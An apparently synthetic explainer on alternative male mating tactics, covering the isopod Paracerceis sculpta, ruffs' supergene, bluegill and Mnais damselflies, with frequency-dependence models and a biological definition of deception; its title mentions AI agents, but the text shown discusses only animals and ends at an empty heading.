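# Alternative reproductive tactics: inherited types, conditional fallbacks, and what they suggest about deception among AI agents

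## Why some males sneak or mimic females, and the two explanations

Alternative reproductive tactics are distinct ways that members of the same sex and species obtain mates or fertilisations. In many animals, some males hold a territory or build a nest and court the females that come to it, while others do neither and mate by stealth, speed or passing as females. Biologists have described such differences in mites, beetles, fish, frogs, lizards, birds and primates. Females have alternative tactics too. For example, a female digger wasp may dig a burrow for her young or take over one that another female dug.

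These differences are puzzling because natural selection favours whatever leaves the most offspring, so the better way of mating ought to replace the worse one. Chance can also eliminate variants over time, as Falk, Webster and Rubenstein note in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* (2026). Yet the forms persist side by side, often with quite different bodies. In scarab beetles of the genus *Onthophagus*, large males grow horns and guard the entrance to a tunnel that holds a female. Small males grow stubs or no horns, and reach the female by slipping past the guard or digging a side tunnel.

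### Guarding and parasitic males

In most of these cases, some males gain access to females by displaying, building, fighting or looking after eggs, which uses energy, causes injuries and attracts predators. Other males avoid these burdens by exploiting their rivals' efforts. Taborsky, Oliveira and Brockmann (2008), in *The evolution of alternative reproductive tactics*, call the first group "bourgeois" and the second "parasitic". A plainer name for a bourgeois male is a guarding male.

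Males between the two forms tend to do badly. A medium-sized bluegill sunfish is too small to compete with the large nest-holders and too large to reach the females unnoticed, so selection works against him and the two forms stay distinct. Taborsky and colleagues expect distinct forms like these more often in males than in females, because even a parasitic female has to produce the eggs. But Wang, Abbott and colleagues, in *Female alternative reproductive tactics* (2024), find no strong empirical or theoretical study that supports this expectation.

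Three species have been especially important for the theory.

| Species | Guarding male | Parasitic males |
|---|---|---|
| Marine isopod (*Paracerceis sculpta*), a small crustacean that breeds inside sponges | Alpha: large, fights for sole access to the females in a sponge | Beta: medium-sized, resembles a female. Gamma: small, sneaks |
| Ruff (*Philomachus pugnax*), a wading bird | Independent or resident: dark plumage, defends a court on the lek, the males' shared display ground | Satellite: white plumage, shares a resident's court, does not mimic females. Faeder: rare, resembles a female |
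| Bluegill sunfish (*Lepomis macrochirus*), a freshwater fish | Parental: builds a nest, guards the eggs and young | Sneaker: small and young, darts into a nest during spawning. Satellite: older, mimics a female |

The word "satellite" means different things in the last two rows. A ruff satellite is openly male, and the resident may benefit from his presence, since some females seem to prefer courts with two males. A bluegill satellite gets into the nest because the owner mistakes him for a female, so his counterpart among ruffs is the faeder.

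### Strategies, tactics and three ways to keep both

In *Alternative reproductive strategies and tactics* (1996), Gross defined terms that later authors still use or dispute. A strategy is an inherited rule that allocates an animal's effort among ways of reproducing. A tactic is a behaviour or body form that the rule produces. "Fight if larger than a certain size, otherwise sneak" and "fight with probability 0.3, sneak with probability 0.7" are both strategies, and fighting and sneaking are the tactics they produce.

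Fitness here means the average number of offspring a male sires in his lifetime, counting males that die young or never mate. Suppose that one guarding male in ten survives to hold a nest and sires 50 young, while half of all sneakers survive to breed and sire 10 each. Both tactics average five offspring, but someone who watched only the breeding adults would think guarding was far more successful. Something like this may happen in the swordtail *Xiphophorus nigrensis*, a small fish in which large males win more matings and small males more often survive to breed. Ryan, Pease and Morris calculated equal fitness for the two, but their confidence limits were so broad that they doubted the result.

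The last term is evolutionary stability, an idea from the biologist John Maynard Smith. In his letter *The group delusion* (2010), Richard Dawkins defines a strategy as stable if no alternative does better when most individuals already follow it.

Gross used these terms to distinguish three ways in which different tactics can coexist. In the first, which he called alternative strategies, individuals carry different alleles (versions of a gene), and each allele produces its own type of male. The types must have equal average fitness, because otherwise the more successful allele would spread until it was the only one left. Negative frequency dependence keeps them equal. A type does better when it is rare and worse when it is common, so the population settles at a stable mixture.

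In a mixed strategy, all individuals carry the same rule, which chooses between fighting and sneaking at random, with set odds. Each animal either fights some of the time and sneaks the rest, or develops into one form or the other. As with alternative strategies, frequency dependence should keep the average fitness of the two tactics equal, but unlike with alternative strategies, fighters and sneakers should not differ in the alleles that control the choice.

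A conditional strategy also gives everyone the same rule, but the choice depends on the individual's status, meaning its competitive standing. Strong animals use one tactic and weak animals the other. The tactics' average fitnesses can stay unequal indefinitely, because they yield equal fitness only at the switchpoint, the status at which an individual should change from one to the other. In horseshoe crabs, younger and stronger males pair with a female, while older males, typically in poor condition, crowd around the pair as satellites. Gross reports that a satellite fertilises about 40 per cent of the female's eggs and the paired male about 60 per cent. These are shares of one spawning, not lifetime totals, but they suggest how a weak male can make what Dawkins called "the best of a bad job", doing worse than his rivals but as well as he can.

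The mixed strategy has fared worst of the three. Its best-known early candidate was the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*, whose females nest in burrows and occasionally share one. Brockmann, Grafen and Dawkins, in *Evolutionarily stable nesting strategy in a digger wasp* (1979), tested two models against field records from two North American populations. The first model assumed that some females start burrows and others join them, which benefits the founders. The data clearly contradicted it. The second model assumed that some females dig burrows and others enter existing ones. Diggers often abandon a burrow that has become temporarily unusable, and a wasp that enters it later avoids having to dig. She cannot tell an abandoned burrow from an occupied one, so females sometimes share a burrow by accident. Sharing is harmful because the two females fight whenever they meet and only one of them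 lays an egg. This model's numerical predictions fitted one population very well but failed in the other. As a mixed strategy requires, individual wasps did not specialize in digging or entering.

Gross later set a stricter standard for identifying a mixed strategy, requiring equal fitnesses, demonstrated frequency dependence, no genetic difference between the individuals, and a purely probabilistic choice between tactics. He knew of no mixed reproductive strategy within a sex that met this standard, and wrote that earlier proposed examples had either lost their support or been misclassified. The wasp model also falls short, since it works in only one of two populations.

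That leaves two serious explanations, inherited types and conditional strategies. Gross thought conditional strategies were far more common, with hundreds of likely examples compared with a handful of candidates for inherited types. The imbalance is probably real, but he held the two explanations to different standards of evidence. He required proof that the alleles segregate in Mendelian fashion before accepting a case as inherited types. He counted cases as conditional because that was the most obvious interpretation, though he acknowledged that no study had yet demonstrated all the defining features of a conditional strategy.

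### What sets a tactic, and whether it can change

Discussions of these two explanations often confuse what sets the tactic, an allele or a condition, with whether the animal can change it afterwards. A tactic set by a condition can still last for life, so a lifelong tactic isn't necessarily genetic.

The beetles are a clear counterexample. Researchers can shift male larvae towards or away from growing horns by changing their diet, so conditions set the tactic, but an adult beetle cannot grow horns later. Similarly, in the bee *Perdita portalis*, the amount of food a mother provides determines how large her son grows as a larva, and that size determines whether he becomes a flightless fighter with big jaws or a small winged male that mates outside the nest. Both types of male bee keep their form for life, and neither needs a special allele.

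Male tree lizards come in two colour forms that differ in territorial behaviour. When experimenters castrated males on the day of hatching, all of them grew into one form; when they gave hatchlings testosterone, nearly all grew into the other. A brief hormone signal early in life can therefore fix an adult's body and behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show whether genes or surroundings normally set the hormone level.

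Other animals do change tactics. Male guppies court less and sneak more when an experimenter shows them a model predator. In the Mediterranean wrasse *Symphodus ocellatus*, the change takes years. Some males sneak in their first season and act as satellites in their second, while others go from satellite to nest owner. Taborsky and colleagues sort tactics by reversibility into simultaneous (the animal can use either at any time), sequential (one follows the other as it grows) and fixed.

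Growth records can separate the last two. If small sneakers and large guarding males are younger and older fish on the same growth curve, the sneakers probably become guarding males in time. If their ages overlap and their growth curves differ, they are on separate life paths. *Growth and age differences between two male alternative reproductive tactics*, a study of the plainfin midshipman fish, explains the method. However, separate growth curves don't show why a fish started on one path and not the other. In bluegill, for example, parasitic males go from sneaker to satellite as they grow but never become parentals. But Taborsky and Brockmann reported in *Alternative reproductive tactics and life history phenotypes* (2010) that nobody yet knew how far heredity decides which path a male takes.

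The word "conditional" makes the confusion worse because it is used in different senses. The midshipman study uses it for reversible tactics, where one animal can switch rapidly between them. Gross uses it for tactics caused by a rule that responds to status, which include the hornless beetle's. Taborsky and Brockmann point out that the broad sense of the word fits virtually every known case, while the strict sense fits only animals that can use either tactic at any moment. It is safer to keep "conditional" for the cause and to say separately whether the tactic is fixed or flexible.

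### The dispute over "strategy" and "tactic"

Taborsky and Brockmann also object to Gross's basic distinction. To call something a strategy in his sense, one has to know about the genes behind it, but field biologists observe bodies and behaviour and almost never know the genetics. Nearly every trait also depends on both genes and environment, so the border between different strategies and different outputs of one strategy is vague. Taborsky and Brockmann therefore treat "strategy" and "tactic" as synonyms and prefer "tactic".

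Some animals don't fit neatly into either explanation. In the mite *Rhizoglyphus robini*, fighter males sire a high proportion of fighters, which suggests inherited types, but a poor diet during development produces fewer fighters, which suggests a conditional rule. Radwan and Klimas looked for the negative frequency dependence that should keep inherited types in balance but did not find it.

Gross had anticipated part of the problem. He argued that sons can resemble their fathers without any allele for a tactic, because body size is partly heritable, so big fathers have big sons, which grow horns under a rule that every male shares. He therefore demanded Mendelian evidence. But when Emlen bred beetles for seven generations from the males with the longest or the shortest horns for their body size, the body size at which horns develop shifted in both lines. This switchpoint is therefore heritable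 and differs among males in one population, whereas Gross's definition requires males to be genetically alike in how they decide.

So the objection is right about the evidence, but it is weaker as a reason for merging the two words. Without a separate word for the rule, it is hard to say that a horned and a hornless beetle may be following the same rule.

Falk and colleagues also object that Gross's classes describe how the forms develop, which does not explain why selection keeps them. A conditional tactic can be under negative frequency-dependent selection, just as an inherited one can. This is correct but slightly unfair to Gross, whose chart lists conditional strategies as occurring "with or without" frequency dependence. Evidence of frequency dependence therefore cannot by itself show that the types are inherited.

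### Deception without intention

Some parasitic males deceive their rivals, and biologists have a definition of deception that doesn't require knowing what an animal is thinking. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, say deception occurs when three conditions hold: a receiver registers a signal from a sender; the receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the signal had its usual meaning; and that meaning is false in this instance.

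A bluegill satellite meets all three conditions. He approaches a nest looking and behaving like a female. Such a visitor is normally a mate, so the appropriate response for the nest owner is to let her in. The satellite then takes part when a real female spawns, and his benefit is fitness, measured in offspring. Requiring a benefit separates deception from error, because an animal that gives an alarm call by mistake misleads its neighbours but gains nothing. The definition does not require the satellite to intend anything, because the effect on each fish's fitness is the same either way.

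Not every parasitic male deceives in this sense. A bluegill sneaker, for example, hides near a nest and darts in to steal fertilisations without sending a false signal. Hauser would widen the definition to include an animal that profits by withholding a signal it would typically give. Searcy and Nowicki are sceptical. They argue that an animal that calls only when it finds more food than it can eat is following a consistent convention, and that staying silent about smaller finds does not break that convention.

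Female mimicry becomes less effective as mimics become more common relative to real females, because nest owners then gain less by trusting a female appearance. Searcy and Nowicki, in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception* (2019), expect signals at evolutionary equilibrium to be reliable on average, so that receivers do better by responding to them than by ignoring them. A nest owner that turned away every fish that looked female would lose his real mates as well. Falk and colleagues stress that the ratio of mimics to females matters for mimicry, whereas a sneaker's success depends on how many guarding males there are to exploit. They add that researchers often call a male a female mimic without measuring how often rivals meet mimics and real females, or whether that changes how well the mimicry works. Sometimes the only evidence is that the male looks female to a human observer,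 and they cite Jukema and Piersma's 2006 paper on the faeder ruffs as an example.

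## How inherited male types persist at equal fitness: the marine isopod

Negative frequency dependence is the standard explanation for how two inherited types of male persist side by side. The marine isopod *Paracerceis sculpta* is one of the few animals in which biologists have measured whether the types do equally well.

### How a rare type loses its advantage

Suppose a population has 100 males and 100 females. Twenty guarding males hold harems of five females each, and the other guarding males get no mates. A lone sneaker in a harem fertilises 30 per cent of the eggs, equivalent to all the eggs of one and a half females. Sneakers spread out among the harems as much as they can, but once there are more than 20 sneakers, some must share the 30 per cent.

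| Sneakers among the 100 males | Average mates per sneaker | Average mates per guarding male |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 1.50 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 1.75 |

While sneakers are rare, each has a harem to himself and does better than the average guarding male, who probably has no harem. Once there are more than 20 sneakers, they compete with one another, so their average falls. The average for guarding males rises because fewer of them share the 70 per cent that the sneakers leave. The two averages are equal when there are 30 sneakers.

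Shuster's *Alternative Mating Strategies* calculates each type's share of the next generation by multiplying its current share by its fitness divided by the average fitness of all types. In the example, males always average one mate each, and a 10 per cent share of sneakers grows to 15 per cent, then 22.5, then 30, where it stays. If sneakers reached 60 per cent, they would drop back to 30. The calculation assumes that sons always have their father's type, but real sons also inherit genes from their mothers, which slows the change.

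At the balance point, sneakers make up 30 per cent of the males and father 30 per cent of the young. Likewise, a type that makes up 4 per cent of males needs to father only 4 per cent of the young to keep its share, so a rare type isn't necessarily failing.

Shuster compares this with the sex ratio. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so if 40 males and 60 females produce 120 young, the males average three each and the females two. Parents therefore gain by having sons. He also expects the shares of the male types to tend to swing back and forth, in some species within months or weeks, because selection on mating success is strong. Either type could therefore be ahead in a single season's sample, even if their long-term fitness is equal.

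### Why equal averages do not prove separate types

Instead of 30 sneakers and 70 guarding males, the population could have 100 males that all carry the same rule, "sneak with probability 0.3, otherwise guard". This is a mixed strategy. On average 30 of them would sneak, and both tactics would still yield one mate per male. An observer could not tell the two populations apart by counting the males and testing the paternity of every brood.

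Whenever there are two tactics, equal fitness fits both a mixed strategy and a population of two genetic types. Sherratt, Beatty and colleagues (2025), in *Territorial-sneaker games with non-uniform interactions and female mate choice*, cite Maynard Smith's result that if a mixed strategy is stable, so is a population of the two genetic types. Equal fitness could also arise under a conditional strategy, which allows the tactics' average fitness to differ but doesn't require it.

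Breeding records can distinguish inherited types from a mixed strategy. If the types are inherited, sneakers should have more sneaker sons than guarding males do, whereas both should have the same mix of sons if every male carries the same rule for choosing a tactic at random. Watching whether males change tactics would not distinguish them, because a male that chooses at random can also keep the same tactic for life.

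### How much a sneaker has to steal

The first sneakers in the example spread because they took 30 per cent of a harem. The minimum share they needed to spread depends on how many guarding males go without mates. Shuster derives this minimum from his work with Michael Wade, as follows.

Let R be the average number of mates per guarding male, counting the males that get none. Let p₀ be the fraction that get none. The remaining guarding males share all the females, so each holds an average harem of

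H = R / (1 − p₀).

A rare sneaker enters one of these harems and fertilises a share s of it, which gives him s × H mates. Sneakers increase if this is more than the average guarding male gets:

s × H > R, which simplifies to s > 1 − p₀.

R cancels out, so the threshold depends only on the fraction of guarding males without mates. Shuster gets the same inequality by setting R to 1, which makes the threshold 1/H, and then replacing 1/H with 1 − p₀.

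With R = 1 and p₀ = 0.8, one guarding male in five holds a harem, and the average harem has five females. The average guarding male therefore gets one female, so a sneaker needs more than 20 per cent of a harem to do better. If only half the guarding males were unmated, he would need more than half a harem. If all of them had mates, sneakers could not become established. Shuster takes the harem of five from an African cichlid fish, *Pelvicachromis pulcher*.

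Shuster writes in one sentence that the threshold is 20 per cent of the average guarding male's fitness. This must be a slip, because a type with a fifth of the average fitness would soon disappear. In his equations, the threshold is 20 per cent of the fertilisations in a harem, or a fifth of what a successful guarding male would otherwise have.

In this example, a field study that missed the unmated males would overestimate the guarding males' average at five mates each instead of one. The error occurs even without harems. When Shuster lets 100 females mate at random with 100 males, the males average one mate each, but those that mate average 1.56. In 2003 he and Wade used the same point to challenge the idea that many parasitic males make the best of a bad job.

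The inequality is simplified in that it assumes every sneaker gets into a harem. If only half did, those that did would need twice the share, so a fair comparison has to include unmated sneakers. The inequality also leaves out differences that arise before adulthood. If guarding males took longer to mature than sneakers, or died more often before breeding, sneakers could spread with a smaller share.

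### Three kinds of male in one sponge

*Alternative Reproductive Behaviors* (Shuster, 1987) described three forms of male in *P. sculpta* from the northern Gulf of California. The largest, the alpha, settles at the mouth of a sponge's cavity with his tail end facing out. An occupied sponge attracts females, which enter, moult, mate and brood their young there. Each female breeds only once. She loses her mouthparts in the moult, so she feeds the developing young from stored reserves.

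Alphas average 6.6 mm in length, betas 4.3 mm and gammas 2.7 mm, according to Shuster's 1992 paper *The Reproductive Behaviour of α-, β-, and γ-Male Morphs in Paracerceis sculpta*. Betas are close in size to females, which average 4.9 mm. Alphas made up 82 per cent of the males in the population, betas 4 per cent and gammas 14 per cent. A later paper by Saunders and Shuster, *Bateman Gradients and Alternative Mating Strategies in a Marine Isopod*, gives betas 15 per cent and gammas 4 per cent, though both papers cite the same 1991 study. The later paper probably swapped the two figures, since the 1992 paper also describes betas in words as the rarer form.

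For the 1992 paper, Shuster watched the isopods in artificial sponges under red light. Alpha males fought each other for the sponges, and residents kept theirs in 67 of 84 trials against intruders of the same size and age, mainly because a male wedged into the cavity is hard to dislodge. One intruder gripped a resident and pulled for about 17 minutes before getting him out.

Betas got in by courting the alpha. They touched him as a female does, and he responded as if to a female. This is deception in Searcy and Nowicki's sense, like that of the bluegill satellite. Gammas approached indirectly and repeatedly tried to slip past the alpha, without sending a false signal. He fought back with his legs and tail and often evicted them. Shuster suggests that their small size helps them stay once inside.

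Both parasitic forms, betas and gammas, preferred alphas with receptive females to alphas whose females had already bred. Betas also preferred sponges with many receptive females to sponges with few. They even preferred an alpha with no females to one whose females had already bred, although receptive females tend to choose sponges that others already occupy. Shuster could not explain this last preference.

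In the 1987 study, gammas had the largest sperm stores relative to body length and alphas had the smallest, as expected if gammas usually compete with another male's sperm in the same sponge.

### From a bad job to equal success

At first, in 1987, Shuster suggested that betas and gammas persisted despite lower fitness because they did better than the weakest alphas. He did not yet know whether the differences between the forms were genetic. None of the 53 males he kept in the laboratory changed form through moulting or growth, which shows that the forms are fixed for life but doesn't show that they are inherited.

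Four years later, he and Wade had reversed both positions. *Equal mating success among male reproductive strategies in a marine isopod* (Shuster and Wade, 1991) described the forms as genetically discrete and reported that they had equivalent average reproductive success in two years of monthly population samples. In his later chapter, Shuster lists the isopod among species whose adult form is fixed from birth, citing his 1997 work with Sassaman. The isopod males therefore seem unlikely to follow the random rule that could mimic inherited types.

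Shuster and Wade also divided the variation in male success into differences among males of the same form, such as an alpha with ten females and an alpha with none, and differences between the average success of each form. Differences between forms accounted for less than 0.10 per cent of the total opportunity for sexual selection, a measure based on the variance in male success. Almost all the variation was therefore among males of the same form.

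That percentage is weaker evidence than it sounds, because rare forms add little to the total variance even when they do badly. In the example of 100 males, before any sneakers appear, the variance in mates is 4. Suppose a form making up 4 per cent of such a population had 20 per cent fewer mates than everyone else. The gap would account for only about 0.04 per cent of the variance, yet at that rate the form would lose roughly nine-tenths of its share in ten generations. The evidence for equality therefore comes mainly from the averages themselves and the fact that they held for two years.

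The alleles that determine the forms also fitted the Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium, the genotype proportions that random mating produces when nothing disturbs them. Shuster and Wade interpreted this as evidence that natural selection did not favour any of the forms. The evidence is weak because random mating restores these proportions each generation, so differences in how many young the forms sire would have little effect on them.

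### Why harem size matters

Even if the forms are equally successful on average, their success can differ within a single sponge. Saunders and Shuster report that betas and gammas sharing a sponge with an alpha tend to be more successful than he is, particularly when the harem is large. They suggest that the smaller males may be better at guarding individual females or inseminating them repeatedly.

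Harem size varies widely. In the 1987 sample, 215 sponges held an alpha, along with 0 to 11 females. The median was one, and 61 of the alphas (28 per cent) had none. The 1992 paper mentions harems of up to 19 females with a single male. Harem size varies partly because females copy one another's choice of sponge. *Female copying and sexual selection in a marine isopod crustacean, Paracerceis sculpta* finds that copying makes harem sizes more uneven and gives betas and gammas more large groups to invade.

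The opening that this creates, a "mating niche" in the words of that 1991 paper, may partly explain why the three forms persist.

The invasion condition helps here, but applying it mechanically would be misleading. With 28 per cent of alphas unmated, a parasitic male would need more than 72 per cent of an average harem, which looks like a lot to take from a resident. The 28 per cent is only a rough guide to p₀, because counting alphas without a sponge would lower the threshold and excluding males that might have attracted females later would raise it. More importantly, betas and gammas don't enter harems at random. In a harem three times as large as the average alpha's, a third of the fertilisations is enough to match him, so betas and gammas can make up for a modest share of each harem by preferring crowded sponges.

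### What the 2019 mating experiment tested

The forms could also have differed in fitness if small males ran out of sperm or fathered fewer young per mate. Saunders and Shuster tested this in 2019 by giving each of 14 alphas, 14 betas and 13 gammas one to five females in succession. Each pairing lasted 24 hours, and the researchers counted the young from all 86 females. After adjusting for the females' size, they found no detectable difference in the number of young by the father's form or by the female's place in the sequence.

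The Bateman gradient, which measures how many more offspring an animal has for each additional mate, was about 88 young for alphas, 80 for betas and 69 for gammas, with no significant difference among them. For females it was about 2 and not distinguishable from zero, although that estimate came from only six females.

Saunders and Shuster conclude that male success varies because of differences in access to mates, not in sexual competence. The experiment supports the claim about competence better than the claim about access. No male had a rival, and the researchers supplied the females, so the results don't show how the forms fare in a shared sponge. The samples were also small, and the standard errors for alphas and gammas were about 25 young per mate, large enough to hide a real difference between them.

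### How far the later work answers Gross

Gross's objections to the isopod case concerned paternity data, maturation time, mortality and the lack of a test of frequency dependence. The evidence on paternity is reasonably good. Shuster used genetic markers to compare the fertilisation success of the three forms, and he reports that all three sire young in the field. In the 2019 experiment, the three forms were about equally fertile when alone with a female. A stronger test would identify the fathers of many wild broods, from harems of different sizes, and include the males that sired none.

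The 1987 study found no significant difference in survival among 21 alphas, 13 betas and 19 gammas in the laboratory, but these were adults kept in plastic cups, safe from predators and rivals. Neither this comparison nor the 2019 experiment followed males from birth, so they don't show how long each form takes to mature or how many die before maturity. A gamma is less than half the length of an alpha, and if he matures sooner, equal mating success among adults would understate his fitness.

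Frequency dependence has the least direct support. Shuster wrote in 1992 that a male's share of fertilisations varied with the density of receptive females and "evidently" with the relative frequency of other male types. Changes in the shares of the three forms in nature would fit frequency dependence, but a changing environment could also produce such changes. A direct test would be to make one form rarer or more common and see whether its success changed in the opposite direction.

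Shuster suggests why such simple inheritance is so unusual. Drawing on models by Slatkin, he argues that frequency dependence favours additional genes that bring the forms' fitnesses closer together. As these accumulate, inheritance that began with one or a few genes becomes complex. If he is right, frequency dependence maintains different forms more often than Gross's short list of inherited types suggests. His hypothesis comes from theory, and the isopod studies don't test it.

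### Do guarding males die younger?

*Mnais* damselflies allow a better test of survival in the wild. In the Japanese species *M. costalis*, orange-winged males defend egg-laying sites, while clear-winged males perch nearby and try to intercept females. Crosses produced ratios of the two male types consistent with control by a single gene. Territorial males fight, display and are easy to see, so we might expect them to die sooner.

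In *Similar Survival Rates of Territorial and Sneaker Males in a Polymorphic Damselfly*, Tsubaki, Hooper and colleagues (2025) compared the survival of the two male types using five field studies from 1992 to 2007, in which they marked more than 3,800 insects. Their models separately estimated the chance that an insect survived to the next day and the chance that observers saw it if it did. A damselfly seen on days 1 and 4 but not in between must have been alive on days 2 and 3, so such gaps show how often observers miss living males of each type.

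The researchers found no clear difference in survival between the two forms in any year. Orange-winged males were easier to spot, so they appeared to survive better when the researchers did not account for this. An earlier analysis of the 1992 data had found that clear-winged males lived longer, but only by assuming that all the insects emerged on the same day. Clear-winged males tend to emerge later, so that analysis probably compared younger clear-winged males with older orange-winged ones, which would make the clear-winged form seem longer-lived.

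Four of the five studies compared forms within *M. costalis*. The fifth compared orange-winged *M. costalis* with clear-winged males of another species, so it is less relevant to the question. The models also cannot distinguish a dead insect from one that has left the area. In 1992, clear-winged males moved about 22 metres a day and orange-winged males 14. If this meant that more clear-winged males left for good, the analysis would underestimate their survival.

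Similar survival does not show that the two types have equal fitness. Orange-winged males hold territories for only part of their lives and may get many matings on those days, while clear-winged males may spread their matings more evenly. A 2025 meta-analysis by Da Silva and colleagues, which Tsubaki and colleagues cite, found no strong evidence of a difference in reproductive success between tactics fixed at birth. These findings don't supply the missing isopod data, but they weaken the assumption that guarding males must live shorter lives in exchange for their matings.

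### When neither type can take over

Sherratt and colleagues used the same damselflies to work out when territorial males and sneakers should coexist. In their model, fertilising a female is worth V. A fight between two males of the same type costs each of them C, and displaying to a female costs a territorial male d. When a territorial male and a sneaker compete for a female, the territorial male fertilises her with probability q. Only a fraction m of encounters between males involve a female at all. Simplified, the payoffs are:

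| Payoff to | Meeting a territorial male | Meeting a sneaker |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial male | m(V − d)/2 − C | m(qV − d) |
| Sneaker | m(1 − q)V | mV/2 − C |

This example uses V = 1 and the paper's default values of C = 0.1, d = 0.05 and m = 0.4, and assumes that territorial males win 60 per cent of their contests with sneakers. When sneakers are rare, they gain 0.16 per encounter and territorial males gain 0.09, so sneakers increase. When territorial males are rare, they gain 0.22 and sneakers gain 0.10, so territorial males increase. If males meet at random, the population settles at about 63 per cent territorial males, and both types then average about 0.14 per encounter.

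The two types do not always coexist. If territorial males win 80 per cent of the contests, a rare sneaker has a payoff of only 0.08 and cannot invade. Greater fitness losses from fighting, or more fights with no female present, make coexistence more likely because they hurt males that meet their own type. In the field, 40 to 70 per cent of *Mnais* males have orange wings. The model's 63 per cent falls within that range, but this doesn't test the model, because the fitness losses it assumes don't come from measurements.

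Males don't meet at random. Observers of one *Mnais* species recorded 129 encounters between males of different types, 82 between two orange-winged males, and 25 between two clear-winged males. Unequal meeting rates like these move the balance point without changing whether a rare type can invade. They can also make the outcome depend on the starting mixture. Female choice can have a similar effect, though nobody has yet shown directly that *Mnais* females prefer either type.

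A stable mixture can also break down when conditions change. Where *M. costalis* and its relative *M. pruinosa* live apart, each species has both kinds of male. In many places in central Japan where they live together, all *M. costalis* males have orange wings and all *M. pruinosa* males have clear ones. In the model, this happens most readily when females choose mates partly to avoid the wrong species. Females of the rarer species are more likely to choose the wrong species, so they can come to prefer a type of male that would otherwise be a worse choice, and the other type disappears from their species. In some western populations, where the two species have probably lived together longest, both have two kinds of male again, with new wing colours.

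## Ruffs: inherited fighters, satellites and female mimics

The evidence that the three types of male ruff are inherited is unusually strong, because geneticists have found and sequenced the piece of chromosome that separates them. Females carry the same piece of chromosome, and one version of it seems to harm them badly, which complicates the idea of equal fitness.

### Who deceives whom on the lek

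An independent's court on the lek measures about one square metre. A satellite that shares it displays submissively beside the owner and mates when the owner is briefly distracted (Loveland, Zemella and colleagues, 2025, *A single gene orchestrates androgen variation underlying male mating morphs in ruffs*). Faeders, the female mimics, are the smallest males. They grow no ornamental feathers and do not court, but sneak copulations. *Distinct space-use patterns are associated with alternative reproductive tactics in lekking ruffs* (Spezie, Dinya and colleagues, 2026) puts satellites at 10 to 20 per cent of wild ruffs and faeders at 1 to 2 per cent. Nearly all the rest are independents.

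Satellites don't deceive independents, which treat them differently from rival independents. Faeders probably do deceive in Searcy and Nowicki's sense. In a 2015 news report for *The Scientist*, Akst writes that faeders avoid alerting the dominant males.

That is plausible, but the evidence is thinner than the usual description suggests. Spezie and colleagues fitted their males with coloured tags partly so that they could tell faeders from females on video. This is evidence that people confuse the two, which is the kind of evidence for mimicry that Falk and colleagues had already criticised. A record of how independents respond to faeders and to real females on the same lek would be better evidence.

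### Can a satellite become territorial?

Some independents don't hold courts either. Young or weak ones, called marginals, wander like satellites until they can win a court. Ruffs therefore have a conditional tactic within an inherited type. A satellite might conceivably switch tactics too if a court became free.

Spezie and colleagues tested this in captivity in 2023 and 2024. Each year they set up five enclosures, measuring 4 by 5 metres, with five males and 15 or 16 females in each. One enclosure held only independent males, one only satellites and one only faeders. The other two each held three independents, a satellite and a faeder. Cameras recorded the males' positions throughout the breeding season.

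Independents kept to smaller areas that overlapped less, while satellites and faeders ranged widely over one another's areas. Satellites and faeders did not become territorial even when no independents were present. Independents had more testosterone in their blood, but short-term changes in testosterone were not associated with changes in how males used space.

The experiment tested only ten males of each type in single-type enclosures, and the researchers inferred territoriality from the birds' positions rather than from fights. The males averaged about four years old, so the results show that adults are inflexible but not why.

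### The breeding evidence

In 1995 Lank and colleagues reported that a single gene with two alleles determines whether a male becomes an independent or a satellite. The satellite allele is dominant, so a male needs only one copy to become a satellite. Females carry it too, but their type is hidden because they don't display. The researchers later revealed it by giving females testosterone, which made them behave like males of one type or the other.

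Biologists did not describe faeders as a permanent type until 2006. Lank, Farrell and colleagues (2013), in *A dominant allele controls development into female mimic male and diminutive female*, introduced two wild faeders from the Netherlands into a captive flock that had never produced one. Of the 42 sons sired by these males and their faeder sons, 55 per cent were faeders, compared with none of the 171 sons of independents and satellites. This result fits a dominant allele if each faeder father carries one copy and passes it to half his young.

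More surprisingly, almost half of the faeders' 40 daughters were unusually small, with an average minimum weight of 74 grams, compared with 91 grams for other females. Small size may help a male pass as a female, but it has no obvious benefit for a female.

The 2013 work also made two claims that genome sequencing later overturned. First, Lank and colleagues concluded that the satellite and faeder alleles belonged to separate genes, because a genetic map showed no link between them. Second, *Genetic mapping of the female mimic morph locus in the ruff* repeated an earlier expectation that about 90 per cent of satellites carry one copy of the satellite allele, which implies that the rest carry two.

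### A hundred genes that travel together

Two teams published ruff genomes in the same week of November 2015. In *A supergene determines highly divergent male reproductive morphs in the ruff*, one team (Küpper, Stocks and colleagues, 2015) traced satellites and faeders to different versions of one inversion, a reversed stretch of chromosome. It spans about 4.5 million DNA letters and roughly 100 genes. Geneticists estimate that the inversion happened about 3.8 million years ago, based on the number of differences between the inverted and normal sequences.

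When an animal makes eggs or sperm, the two chromosomes of each pair normally swap matching stretches, a process called recombination. An inverted stretch doesn't line up with a normal one, so swaps there are extremely rare and the genes pass to the young as a block, called a supergene. A supergene can preserve sets of variants that work well together, such as those for small size, female-like plumage and unaggressive behaviour, which recombination would otherwise separate.

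Faeders carry the older form of the inversion. The satellite form arose from a rare recombination between a faeder version and a normal chromosome, so satellites have some stretches of DNA like those of faeders and others like those of independents. Their appearance and physiology are also mixed, with ornamental feathers like independents and low testosterone like faeders.

The first estimate, based on differences between satellite and independent sequences, dated this event to about 500,000 years ago. But independents differ from one another about as much in these stretches. Hill, Enbody and colleagues (2023), in *Low Mutation Load in a Supergene Underpinning Alternative Male Mating Strategies*, instead compared the satellite and faeder versions where they share the inverted sequence, and dated the event to about 70,000 years ago.

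One end of the inversion cuts through *CENPN*, a gene for a protein that chromosomes need when cells divide. A bird with one normal copy is healthy, but an embryo with two inverted copies dies, even if one is the satellite version and the other the faeder version. Every living satellite or faeder therefore has one inverted and one normal copy. If he mates with a female without the inversion, half the young inherit it. If both parents carry an inverted copy, a quarter of the embryos die and two-thirds of the survivors are carriers.

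### How satellites and faeders keep their testosterone low

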